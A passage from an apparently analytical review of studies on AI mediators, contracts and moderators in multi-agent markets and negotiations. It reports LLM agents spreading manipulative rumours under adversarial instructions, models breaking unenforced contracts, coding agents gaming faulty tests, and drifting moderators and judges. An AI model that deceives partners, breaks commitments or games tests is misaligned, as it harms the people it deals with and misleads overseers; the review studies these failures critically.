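| Arrangement | What it adds | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A mediator settles the trades that agents delegate | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents cut links to cheats and seek partners with good public scores | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
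| Central regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication alone | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents sign terms with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Agents see scores for everyone's past behaviour | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Agents pay to bring a case before an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | Agents pay 1 point to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 160 | 685 |

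Honest agents earned 29% more with mediation than with communication alone, a lead of 347 points. Only 41 of those points came from the rounds before any cheats arrived. The lead per 50 rounds then grew with each wave of cheats, to 78, 104 and 124 points, as one would expect if the mediator helps mainly by protecting honest agents from cheats.

Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades, and nobody defected in the rest, which were direct. Ng and Shen suggest that the option to use the mediator deterred cheating in direct trades too. But nothing could deter the programmed cheats, so honest agents must have avoided completing direct trades with them. The honest agents also met the same neighbours for up to 200 rounds, which gives even selfish agents a reason to deliver.

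Mediation also reduced the number of trades by a third, from 12,563 with communication alone to 8,330. But the honest agents' combined utility was higher with mediation. Divided by the number of trades, it came to about 3.4 points per trade, compared with 1.7 without mediation, perhaps because fewer trades ended with a cheat keeping the goods.

Gains were less equal under mediation than under the central regulator, a program that watched for agents that cheated often, produced little or hardly traded. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and values near 1 mean that a few have almost everything, mediation scored 0.221 and the regulator 0.068. However, agents under the regulator earned 17% less on average. These figures do not show which arrangement was better for the poorest agents, which a principal choosing a market for its agent would want to know.

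Network rewiring is a less intrusive remedy than mediation because agents choose their own partners, with the help of public scores, and nobody acts in their place. It achieved about 41% of mediation's gain over communication alone.

Punishment did badly, and Ng and Shen's explanation is incomplete. They argue that agents left the cost of punishing to others and that filing fees discouraged complaints. But if agents had simply never punished or complained, they would have done about as well as agents with communication alone. Agents that had these options did much worse, even in the first 50 rounds, when there were no programmed cheats to punish. Something else must have gone wrong, such as honest agents punishing each other.

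### Why contracts failed here

Contracts had the highest average score in *CoopEval*, but in the marketplace they did worse than communication alone. Agents proposed 4,817 contracts, but their partners rejected 723 and let 725 expire without a reply. Of the 3,330 that came due, agents breached 708, or 21.3%. Only about 54% of proposed contracts ended with both sides delivering. Agents made 2,717 trades, less than a quarter as many as with communication alone.

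Ng and Shen give three reasons. Agents saw the penalty clause as a risk when they could trade directly without one. Those that had been penalized became less willing to sign again. Each trade also now had several steps, from proposing and reviewing to signing and delivering, and agents could drop out at any of them. Honest partners went through these steps too, even though they did not need the protection.

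The timing supports the point about friction. Contracts finished 79 points behind communication alone, and 47 of those points came from the first 50 rounds, before there were any cheats. The gap then narrowed with each wave. In the last 50 rounds, when cheats made up nearly half the market, contracts were 4 points ahead. The extra steps add friction to every trade but help only when a partner would otherwise have cheated. Mediation added just one decision per trade.

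Some of the contracts may have expired because of technical faults rather than reluctance. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), language models ran the four companies in a supply chain, and the software recorded failed calls to a model as decisions to order nothing. In the first set of games, this happened in 22 of one model's 288 decisions. A contract that needs several replies has more chances to fail this way than a trade that needs one.

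The contract's design matters as much as the number of steps. In *CoopEval*, contract payments were automatic, and players needed only one contract per game. In the marketplace, each deal needed its own contract, and a party could sign it and then keep the goods, facing a penalty only afterwards.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts that a program carried out. Two agents crossed a board of coloured squares, and each often needed chips that the other held. Under the contract, the program transferred the promised chip as soon as an agent tried to enter the square. This raised their joint score from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. Agents accepted 86% of contracts across all the kinds tested. Contracts left in ordinary language, which a judge model had to interpret at every move, were less successful. On boards where each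 agent needed the other, both reached the goal 46% of the time with an ordinary-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a contract carried out by the program.

An automatic contract does much the same job as the marketplace's mediator, because neither relies on the parties' goodwill for delivery. Newer models also break contracts that nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out supply contracts without enforcement. When their partner kept its side of the deal, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived. Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the partner again, cut the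 rate to between 2.8% and 13.1% but also lowered their profits.

### An attack by rumour

In a second round of tests, Ng and Shen tried to undermine the mediated market. The cheats still never delivered, but DeepSeek-V3 now wrote their messages, with instructions to reduce the honest agents' utility. Ng and Shen revised these instructions five times, using lessons from earlier attempts.

Generic false accusations did little harm because honest agents could check them against the public record of trades. The most damaging messages cited a real trade and added a suspicion about someone's motives, such as that a regular partner was saving its best terms for others. Agents could confirm the trade but could not check the motive. The cheats sent 1,099 such messages in private, along with 766 tempting offers that they would not honour.

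Trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367 in the 50 rounds after the first cheats arrived. Over the whole run, honest agents' utility fell by 13.3%, to 1,350. The percentage slightly understates the damage because it includes 50 rounds without cheats. If those rounds went as they had in the earlier run, the loss over the remaining 150 was about 17%.

This loss is surprising because a trade that both sides delegated was as safe after the rumours as before, so an agent that doubted its partner could have delegated and gone ahead. But the mediator did not reassure agents that their partners weren't giving someone else a better deal, and it could not stop them from wasting attention and goods on false offers.

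### How robust is the result?

Ng and Shen call a mechanism robust if it keeps honest agents' utility positive under the strongest attack they can devise, relative to communication alone under the same attack. They therefore conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken". Keeping utility positive is an easy test to pass, since all eight arrangements, including paid punishment, did so against the silent cheats. The comparison with communication alone is more informative, but they ran the rumour attack only on the market with mediation.

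Agents without a mediator might also have coped. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents relied on gossip to decide whom to help. Two colluding cheats praised each other and spread false criticism, but with most of the models tested, the other agents still ended up better off than the cheats because they compared reports and discounted the false ones. However, agents could check those lies, and checkable lies did little harm in the marketplace either. Neither experiment shows how agents without a mediator respond to suspicions that nobody can check.

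Chance is a more basic problem. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' utility by 14%, to 1,773. Ng and Shen attribute this to extra liquidity, meaning the saboteurs gave the market more partners to trade with. But if these saboteurs never delivered, as in the final version, it is hard to see how they could have helped, and luck is at least as plausible an explanation. The six attacked markets scored between 1,350 and 1,773, a spread of 423 points, wider than mediation's 347-point lead over communication alone. Some of that spread must come from real differences between the attacks, but with one run of each, there is no way to tell how much.

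Other simulations suggest that chance can greatly affect results. When Amar replayed supply-chain games with the same model and the same customer demand, one measure of the swings in a company's orders changed 17-fold from one run to the next, with no technical failures in either. Small differences in early decisions grew as they passed along the chain, and conclusions about how a model handled a fire at the supplier did not hold in the rerun. Agents in a trading network also react to one another's choices, so a few early deals or betrayals could make two runs turn out differently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports variation even among agents working alone. Across 60,000 runs, success rates from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, including at the setting meant to make a model's answers least random.

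Ng and Shen ran each arrangement once, and having 18 agents and 200 rounds does not make up for that. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave copies of one model a personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of conversation about a budget. The conversations shifted the copies' answers to these unrelated questions more than the briefing documents alone did. Agents that have influenced one another are not separate samples, so Zheng and colleagues count each group as one observation. By that standard, Ng and Shen have one observation of each arrangement. The simulation of an online forum in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 runs for this reason.

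Some evidence still favours mediation. All seven markets with mediation, one with silent cheats and six under attack, scored higher than the single market with communication alone, which scored 1,209. That lead is more believable than mediation's 15% lead over network rewiring, because rewiring scored 1,352, two points more than mediation did under the worst attack. Repeated runs of every arrangement, with several models, would show whether even the lead over communication alone is real.

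The honest agents may also have been more reliably honest than ordinary agents would be. Ng and Shen decided which agents would cheat and when, but ordinary agents can start cheating without anyone programming them to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 7% of coding agents working alone broke a rule to pass a faulty test, compared with 33% of agents in the first round of working in teams. The researchers attributed the difference to a promise in the teams' instructions to accept any code that passed the visible tests. Wording that makes cheating look acceptable might likewise lead some of a market's honest agents to cheat.

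The attacks also didn't test the mediator itself. It was part of the simulation's code, so nobody could bribe it, mislead it or talk it into favouring one side. In the final version, Ng and Shen told the saboteurs to vote for a plan without the protective cancellation rule, but the agents had chosen their plan in round 1 and the first saboteurs arrived in round 51. The code also held every agent's stock, so it could guarantee that both halves of a swap happened together. A mediator between real companies could guarantee this only if it controlled the goods or the payment.

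## Two agents whose conversation drifts

The cheating agents in the marketplace did what their designers intended, but an agent can also drift from its role or goal by accident. A moderator, a mediator that steers the conversation instead of proposing terms, could try to correct this drift. However, few researchers have compared moderated conversations with unmoderated ones.

### Why two models can lead each other astray

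A person talking to a chatbot keeps correcting the conversation's course, often without noticing. When two models talk, each one's output becomes the other's input, and nobody outside the loop corrects either of them. If one agent sends a slightly odd message, the other treats it as part of the conversation to continue, and the oddity can grow. If each message were 10% more effusive than the last, effusiveness would increase almost sevenfold over 20 messages.

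Anthropic's Kyle Fish told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that when two models could discuss anything, they turned to their own consciousness and then to increasingly euphoric philosophy. He called this pattern a "spiritual bliss attractor state". An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 followed this pattern.

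*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) suggests two causes besides this feedback. Developers train chat models to be helpful assistants, so a model that plays a customer may slip back into offering help. The transcript's labels may also confuse the model. Chat models learn to write the "assistant" turns in conversations with a "user". If two agents receive the same transcript with the same labels, one of them sees its partner's words labeled "assistant".

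### How often agents change sides

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) measured how often an agent takes on its partner's role. They paired 22 versions of a customer's agent with three versions of a seller's agent, for 66 configurations. The agents booked hotel rooms, traded cars and arranged supplies in more than 2,500 conversations. Each agent had private goals and tools and saw only its partner's messages. A judge model then checked every conversation that ended in a deal for messages better suited to the other agent's role.

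Some agents completely switched roles. When a supplier could not find a type of battery in its catalogue, a buyer running OpenAI's o3 replied with a "formal proposal" to supply 100,000 of the batteries at $3.20 each.

Echoing rates varied greatly by model and task, reaching about 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations in all three settings, while GPT-5 did so in 2–10%. GPT-4o's rate was 58% in car sales and 17% in supply deals. Models that reasoned step by step averaged 32.8%, and those that did not averaged 37.7%. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents, as one would expect if training to serve customers is part of the cause.

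The risk rose as conversations went on, and the first slip came at turn 7.6 on average. Since 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, a designer who counted only completed deals would miss the problem.

But late slips may do little damage. Conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the terms were sometimes already settled when an agent slipped. In one conversation, a guest's agent told the hotel "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" after the hotel had confirmed the room at $140. In another, a slip seems to have helped the buyer. A dealer had asked $36,000 in total for a car with a backup camera. The buyer's agent, talking like a dealer, offered to "include" the camera and keep the price at $35,000, and the dealer agreed. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that the value of deals varied widely within the same set-up, but they did not isolate how much of that variation came from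 echoing.

### Where conversations settle

Ko and Geiping tested whether conversations on set topics also have attractors. They paired seven models in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some debates paired two copies of one model, and others paired two different models. The researchers converted each message into 384 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and subtracted each topic's average.

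When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation ended in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the agents had no assigned sides. The researchers ran selected debates three times, and the runs of each debate ended in similar regions.

When two different models debated, they usually moved closer together. Their final messages were 23.6% closer on average than the final messages from each model's debates with itself. To see which model had moved, let *a* be where model A ends up with a copy of itself, *b* where model B ends up with a copy of itself, and *m* where A ends up when it debates B. The pull on A is

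(*m* − *a*) · (*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|²

The score is 0 if A has not moved towards B's usual endpoint and 1 if it has moved all the way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.266. Haiku also shifted each of its partners more than they shifted it.

Some of this pull may be due to chance. A model's last message varies from run to run, and a second run will tend to look like a move towards the partner even if the partner had no influence. The 23.6% figure does not have this problem, because it compares the distance between two models' messages in each condition.

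The models also picked up each other's habits. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began doing this more. Models paired with GPT-4o mini became more flattering.

More worryingly for negotiations, some agents gave up their assigned positions. On a questionnaire after each turn, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral answers whichever side they had been given, and some GPT agents that started as opponents became supporters. Grok 4.1 kept its strong views. The agents had no deal to make and nothing to lose by conceding, so they might hold out longer in a negotiation. A principal should still test its agent with several partners, because testing the agent against a copy of itself would miss this kind of influence.

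### Remedies that need no third party

The most effective remedy in the Salesforce study was a form with two fields. Each agent had to describe its role in the first field and write its message in the second, and the software passed only the message to the other agent. Each agent therefore stated whose side it was on just before it spoke. With this format, echoing fell to 9%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 70% rate, which came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the researchers tested the form only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models.

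Stronger instructions helped less. Even when the researchers told agents to represent only the customer's interests, Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73%. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that better prompts can reduce echoing but not eliminate it. However, their hotel instructions were confusing. They called the guest's representative a "customer agent", which could also mean someone in customer service, and told it that it had "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which only a hotel would have. The strictest version kept that line, so a clearer prompt might have worked better.

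Reminding agents of their roles backfired. Every few turns, the software added an agent's role to the end of that agent's last message in the transcript. Agents then copied the reminder into their replies, where the other agent could see it, and stayed in the wrong role. Putting the reminder in the agent's private instructions would at least prevent the copying.

Luo and Laban changed how each agent saw the transcript. Their software records who said what, and then gives each agent a version that labels its own messages as its own and the rest as its partner's. The words and their order stay the same. They tested this on conversations between a client with a problem and someone who responds to it. These are the echoing rates when both agents ran the same model:

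| | Shared labels, human readers | Own viewpoint, human readers | Own viewpoint, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 0% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 19% | 0% | 7.2% |

Human readers also found no echoing with the new labels in any of the six pairings of different models. Relabeling requires no extra model or change to the agents' goals, so a designer should check the labels before adding a moderator.

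It may not solve the Salesforce problem, though. The code for the failed reminders treats each agent's own messages as the assistant's, which suggests those agents already saw the conversation from their own viewpoint. If so, they echoed for another reason, such as their training or the feedback between them.

The new labels were also less effective at reducing gradual changes in character. Luo and Laban asked each client the same questions before and during the conversation about its values, how it coped with stress and what motivated it. With the new labels, the answers changed slightly less in most cases, but DeepSeek's answers about motivation showed no reliable difference.

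### What moderators and controllers do

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a moderator to keep three agents in character. The agents played control-room staff in simulations of the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. After each round, the moderator read what everyone had said and checked whether each agent's behaviour fitted its role, the historical record and the stage of the accident. If it did not, the moderator added a note, hidden from the other agents, to that agent's instructions for the next round.

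The moderator issued a note when an agent began recovery too early, reached a better diagnosis than the real operators had, or challenged a superior who had gone unchallenged in reality. In the Three Mile Island simulation, it intervened most often over diagnoses, at a rate of 22.5%, which means it often steered agents away from the right answer. That makes sense in a historical reconstruction, but in a negotiation, a moderator with a fixed idea of how the talks should go could suppress a sensible change of mind.

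All 50 runs used the moderator. Xiao and colleagues say that agents drifted more in earlier trials without it, but they give no figures. In the runs that met their criteria for Three Mile Island, the crew took 134.8 minutes on average to reach the right diagnosis, close to the historical 138. This is weak evidence that the agents behaved like the real crew, because the moderator discouraged them from finding the answer sooner.

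*Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego, 2026) compares its system with an ungoverned conversation. A financial company's agent tries to persuade a simulated website visitor to contact an adviser, while the visitor's agent resists. The system first picks one of four sales approaches, such as showing figures or asking for a smaller commitment. The visitor's agent reports the visitor's resistance on a scale from 1 to 5. If the score stays the same for three turns, the system changes the approach or ends the conversation.

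The system also contains a feedback controller, which works on every turn. It calculates the gap *e* between the target and the visitor's current resistance, and combines the gap now, the sum of all gaps so far and the latest change:

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *K*ᵢ Σ*e* + *K*_d Δ*e*

The constants set how strongly each part counts. The controller then limits which resistance scores the visitor's agent may report next. The permitted range depends on the recent trend and widens as the accumulated gap grows. If the current score is 3 and the controller allows a change of one point, the limits are:

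| Recent trend in resistance | Scores the visitor may report next |
|---|---|
| Falling | 2 or 3 |
| Rising | 3 or 4 |
| Unchanged | 3 or 4 |
| No clear trend | 2, 3 or 4 |

A visitor whose resistance is falling therefore cannot become more resistant on the next turn, which makes the main result hard to interpret. The full system succeeded with 78.1% of visitors, compared with 46.1% for a site agent with only a prompt. But a visitor counted as a success only if they chose to contact an adviser and ended with a low resistance score, and the controller restricted those scores. The prompt-only agent also lacked the full system's choice of sales approaches, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the controller from that of a better pitch.

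The system also pursued the company's goal, so a visitor who preferred to research retirement plans alone counted as a failure even if that was the best choice for them. Grieving visitors agreed to contact an adviser less often with the system (65.6%) than without it (90.1%). A mediator that served both parties would need a measure of what the visitor wanted, and it could not restrict what a real visitor felt.

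The clearest evidence that a third party can reduce drift comes from agents working together. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) had three agents discuss a problem for seven turns and counted a discussion as drifting if its answers got worse. A judge running the same model as the agents compared answers from consecutive turns. When it detected drift, a fourth agent advised the others on improving the discussion. This reduced the number of drifting discussions by 31% and raised accuracy by up to 3.6% for a weaker model.

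Drifting discussions seldom recovered on their own, which favours early advice. Timing also matters in human disputes, but neither people in a dispute nor bargaining agents have an answer key to show that the talks are getting worse, so a moderator may mistake a fair compromise for drift. The three agents in the discussions also shared a goal, so the adviser could help all of them without taking sides.

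### A buyer that speaks as the seller

One of the Salesforce conversations shows how the remedies differ. A hotel's agent said late checkout would cost another $20, bringing the room to $160 a night. The guest's agent, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, replied that it had "saved that offer for you", told the hotel which room it would get and offered further help. The hotel's agent booked the room at $160.

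The guest's agent was supposed to act as the buyer. The sample instructions in the paper set a limit of $150, with one point for each dollar below the limit, minus one for each dollar above it, and three points for late checkout. If this agent had those instructions, the room alone at $140 was worth 10 points. With late checkout at $160, it was worth −10 + 3 = −7 points, so the upgrade lowered the guest's score by 17 points.

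A moderator like the one in the nuclear simulations, which sends its notes after each round, would be too late here because the hotel booked the room in its next message. To prevent the booking, the moderator would have to hold back the guest's message, remind the agent privately that it was the buyer, and let it write a new reply. The moderator might notice from the transcript alone that the agent was speaking in the wrong role, but it would not know that $160 was too much unless the guest had told it the limit.

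With the two-field form, the guest's agent would first have to write something like "agent for a guest booking a room". It would then be less likely to thank the hotel for its business or offer it help. But it could still reply, while sounding like a buyer, that it would take the room for $160.

In a small restart, the software could delete the faulty message and have the agent try again from the hotel's last offer. Becker and colleagues did this in one version of their experiment, allowing some randomness so that the second attempt could differ from the first. In a larger restart, a new copy of the guest's agent could take over with only its original instructions and a summary of the offers so far. That would remove the long conversation, including the hotel's phrases that the first copy had begun to imitate. The summary would have to record every concession, or the new agent might bargain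 for something the hotel had already granted. Both kinds of restart need a way to detect the slip, and neither can undo a booking.

If the principal mainly cares about the price, a simple program could do more than any of these. It would compare each proposed booking with the $150 limit and block this one, whichever role the agent was playing. A similar check could catch the loss-making contracts in the supply negotiations. It would also have let the car buyer keep its $1,000 discount, which a moderator that checked only roles might have stopped.

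### Can the moderator drift too?

A supervisor that joins the conversation can drift with it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an office shop run by an AI agent, Claudius. Anthropic added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and stop Claudius from giving away stock. Both ran on the same model. Staff sometimes found that the two had chatted all night and ended up writing about "eternal transcendence". Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Better prompting later reduced the late-night rambling.

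Cash was a manager and took full part in the conversation. A moderator that reads the transcript and sends occasional private notes is less exposed, because the agents do not reply to it. But it still reads the same text, and if it runs the same model, it may share the agents' blind spots. A different model might help, though Ko and Geiping's mixed pairs also influenced each other.

Even a judge that stays out of the conversation can misread it. When Shekkizhar and colleagues had four models judge the same sample of conversations, the models found echoing in 28.0% to 46.2% of them. In Luo and Laban's tests, the judge reported echoing in 3% to 24% of the conversations with the new labels, depending on the pairing, while human readers found none. A moderator that acted on those reports would needlessly interrupt up to a quarter of conversations, and its corrections could confuse the agents.

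Longer transcripts may make these errors worse. In the nuclear simulations, a separate model scored each finished conversation. It failed to return complete scores for seven of the 30 longer simulations but only one of the 20 shorter ones. Its estimates of how often the crew followed the wrong procedure ranged from 0% to 100% across runs of the same accident, while its other measures varied much less.

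For reasons like these, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues against having a model judge the whole record of another agent's work. An unpredictable judge adds to the agent's unpredictability. The paper's monitor instead turns a programming agent's actions into a graph and uses fixed rules to look for signs of drift. Fixed rules could also check prices, bookings and repeated offers in a negotiation, but they would be worse at telling a polite buyer from one that has started to work for the seller.

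When only a model can make that judgement, a designer could start a new copy for each check and give it the two agents' roles and the last few messages. The copy would have no long conversation of its own in which to drift, though it might miss a slow change. Nobody appears to have measured whether a neutral moderator gets worse as a negotiation goes on. Researchers could insert the same error at turn 5 of some conversations and turn 50 of others, leave a third group without one, and compare how often the moderator catches the error and how often it raises a false alarm.

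## Mediators in disputes between people and between simulated people

Much of the evidence on AI mediators comes from studies of people, or of language models playing people, rather than of agents that bargain on someone's behalf. In the most encouraging experiment, a mediator improved deals that people had already made. The evidence that a mediator can help when talks are failing is weaker, and in one set of simulations the parties moved further towards agreement without a mediator.

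### Improving a deal that already exists

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a mediator that intervenes only after the parties have reached a deal. In their experiment, 344 people bargained in pairs over a web domain that a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small-business owner wanted. Each person earned $3, plus up to $3 more if the final agreement was good for them. The instructions said that terms other than price counted and that partners were not competing for the bonus.

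Pairs in the control group kept whatever they agreed. In the other group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately for three minutes after the deal. The model had the deal and the negotiation transcript but not the confidential instructions, which people could describe or paste in. It then used both interviews to draft a revised agreement, which replaced the first only if both people accepted it.

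Both people accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and thought the agreement was fairer. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of its 75 proposals and mainly added other terms. Every proposal included something besides a price in the space for other terms, but only 16% of these pairs had done so. Most proposals specified when and how the buyer would pay, and who would handle the transfer and its fees.

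### Why the first deal protects both sides

The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa introduced this procedure in 1985 as the "post-settlement settlement." It makes some secrets safer to reveal. Suppose the buyer needs the domain for a product launch next week. Before the price is set, the buyer hides the deadline because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once they have agreed on $2,500, the buyer can mention the deadline with less risk, because if the seller asks too much for a quick transfer, the buyer can reject the revision and still get the domain at the agreed price. The seller can likewise admit to wanting a quick sale.

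An auction experiment by Onderstal and Yang, cited by Yang and Nyarko, suggests that people become more open once the price is fixed. Suppliers knew which location the buyer valued most for a project. Only 42% of bidders recommended that location before the auction, when doing so could lower the price, but 94% of winning suppliers recommended it afterwards.

The first deal doesn't remove every reason to mislead the mediator. A buyer who would pay extra for a quick transfer still has a reason to understate how much the speed is worth to them, just as they would when bargaining over the price. But if the revision fails, both sides keep the first deal instead of ending up with nothing.

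The fallback can also preserve a lopsided deal. In the earlier barter market, suppose A and B have agreed to trade three X for one Y. Moving two more Y to A would add 100 to the total gains, but A has no X left to offer, so B would refuse. A mediator that proposes terms before A and B have a deal doesn't face this obstacle. Money would also remove it, because A could buy each extra Y at any price between 40 and 90.

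Yang and Nyarko told the mediated pairs in advance that an AI system would look for improvements to their deal. A party that expects a revision may also bargain differently the first time, for example by pushing harder on price and leaving the rest to the mediator. That could cause more negotiations to fail, and this mediator can't help a pair without a deal.

### Was it the mediator or the second chance?

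The control pairs had no second round. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that people may have been more satisfied partly because someone had interviewed them or offered them a "win-win" proposal. The mediated pairs also had a second chance to improve their deal. Two people who had agreed on a price might have added a payment date without a mediator if someone had told them to look again.

Results from older systems suggest that a second chance to improve a deal often achieves little by itself. Of 163 pairs who had reached an inefficient deal on Inspire, a negotiation website used in research, 52 entered its post-settlement phase and only 21 improved their deal. Inspire based its suggestions on preferences that people had stated before negotiating, and the pairs had to reopen talks to use them. GPT-4.1 asked about preferences after the deal, and people then only had to say yes or no. These differences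 may explain why GPT-4.1 did better, but the two systems also used different negotiation exercises.

A checklist might do as well as the interviews. Payment dates, transfer fees and proof of ownership are ordinary terms in a sale, and a standard contract could include them without anyone revealing secrets. A fairer experiment would add one group that gets a second round without a mediator and another that gets a checklist. It would also give each term a known value in points. The 87% acceptance rate shows that both people in those pairs were willing to take the new version, but not how much it was worth to them. Since the bonus depended on the whole agreement, people also had a reason to accept any extra terms that looked sensible.

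A mediator can also steer an interview towards its own ideas. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, yet only 29 of the 105 people whose position could be coded wanted it. The model had instructions to suggest possible terms, so it probably raised the subject in many of these interviews.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared private interviews by AI and by professional mediators. In the study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. A system built on GPT-4o estimated the students' preferences with 36% less error than the professionals did. But its messages affirmed what students said about twice as often, and students who spoke to it then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who spoke to a professional rated them as less important. Better instructions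 cut the affirmation rate from 36.6% to 16.8% in a second group of students. No negotiation followed the interviews, so the experiments can't show whether more accurate estimates would have led to better agreements.

### Calming an angry dispute

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediators in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong one, the seller believes the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They can settle by agreeing on a refund, the reviews and apologies. People played the seller in all 164 disputes, and the researchers told them only afterwards that GPT-4o had played the buyer.

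Some disputes had no mediator, and some had a novice human mediator. In the rest, GPT-5 mini rated the need for intervention after each message, and GPT-5 wrote to the parties if the rating exceeded seven out of ten. The human and AI mediators could both see how much each side cared about each issue.

| | Disputes | Ended with someone walking away |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 59 | 54.2% |
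| Novice human mediator | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences are not statistically significant. With groups this small, the results are compatible with the AI mediator preventing about 25 walkouts per 100 disputes or causing about 11.

The effect on emotion was clearer. GPT-4.1 scored the sellers' messages, and the average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. It did not fall significantly after human mediators' messages. It also did not fall significantly in unmediated disputes at the points where GPT-5 mini would have intervened, which makes it less likely that the sellers were calming down by themselves. However, the score combined anger, fear and sadness, and GPT-4.1's ratings of fear and sadness barely correlated with human readers' ratings.

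The claim that AI mediators create value rests on a comparison with novice human mediators, not with unmediated disputes. When the two sides cared about different issues, so that trading concessions could help both, disputes with the AI mediator produced higher joint scores than those with a human one, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the novices, which might explain the difference. But recruits with a page of instructions are a low standard, and professional mediators might have done better.

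The buyer may also have made these disputes unusually hard to settle. More than half of the unmediated disputes against GPT-4o ended without a deal, compared with about one in five in an earlier study where people played both sides of the same scenario.

### When a mediator should stay quiet

Language models can recognise a dispute that is going badly. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded disputes between people and rate the need for a mediator after each exchange. Its ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 in disputes that later failed and 3.2 in those that settled. When 106 people each compared one of its interventions with a novice's, 71 preferred GPT-4's. But the disputes were already over, so the experiment could not show whether intervening would have helped.

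In *ProMediate*, mediators could change the course of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 played between three and six parties in business, healthcare and environmental negotiations, with instructions to compete, avoid conflict or accommodate others, or with no set style. The researchers compared no mediator with two versions built on GPT-4.1. The simple version had basic prompts on when and how to speak, while the other analysed what was going wrong and chose among mediation strategies. A judge model scored agreement throughout, and the table gives the average rise in percentage points from the first ten turns to the last ten:

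| Parties' style | No mediator | Simple mediator | Analytical mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The analytical mediator helped competing and accommodating parties to a similar extent. It made no difference to parties without a set style, and both mediators did worse than no mediator when the parties avoided conflict. Each figure is an average of only 30 conversations, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

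The researchers suggest that intervening can disrupt agreement that is already forming. Parties told to avoid conflict settled the easier topics first, and a mediator that brought up the harder ones would interrupt them. A mediator that spoke often probably also left the parties fewer turns in which to agree, because no party spoke on the mediator's turns and the researchers set the length of each conversation by the number of parties and issues.

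Speaking sooner was not always better. In a test of three models on one case, agreement rose by 9.3 points with o4-mini, the slowest to respond to a drop in agreement, and by 4.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, the fastest. Methods that made the mediator plan its replies had unstable effects in *ProMediConv* (2026), a benchmark of legal mediation. They doubled or tripled the number of tokens the mediator used, and some made the ChatGPT models perform worse.

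The agreement score may miss some benefits of mediation. Agreement often fell just after interventions that the judge rated highly. The researchers attribute this partly to the mediator bringing hidden disagreements into the open. If those disagreements would have surfaced later anyway, an early drop in agreement might be worthwhile. But this is a guess, because the conversations ended without anyone having to carry out a deal.

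### The parties' style matters more

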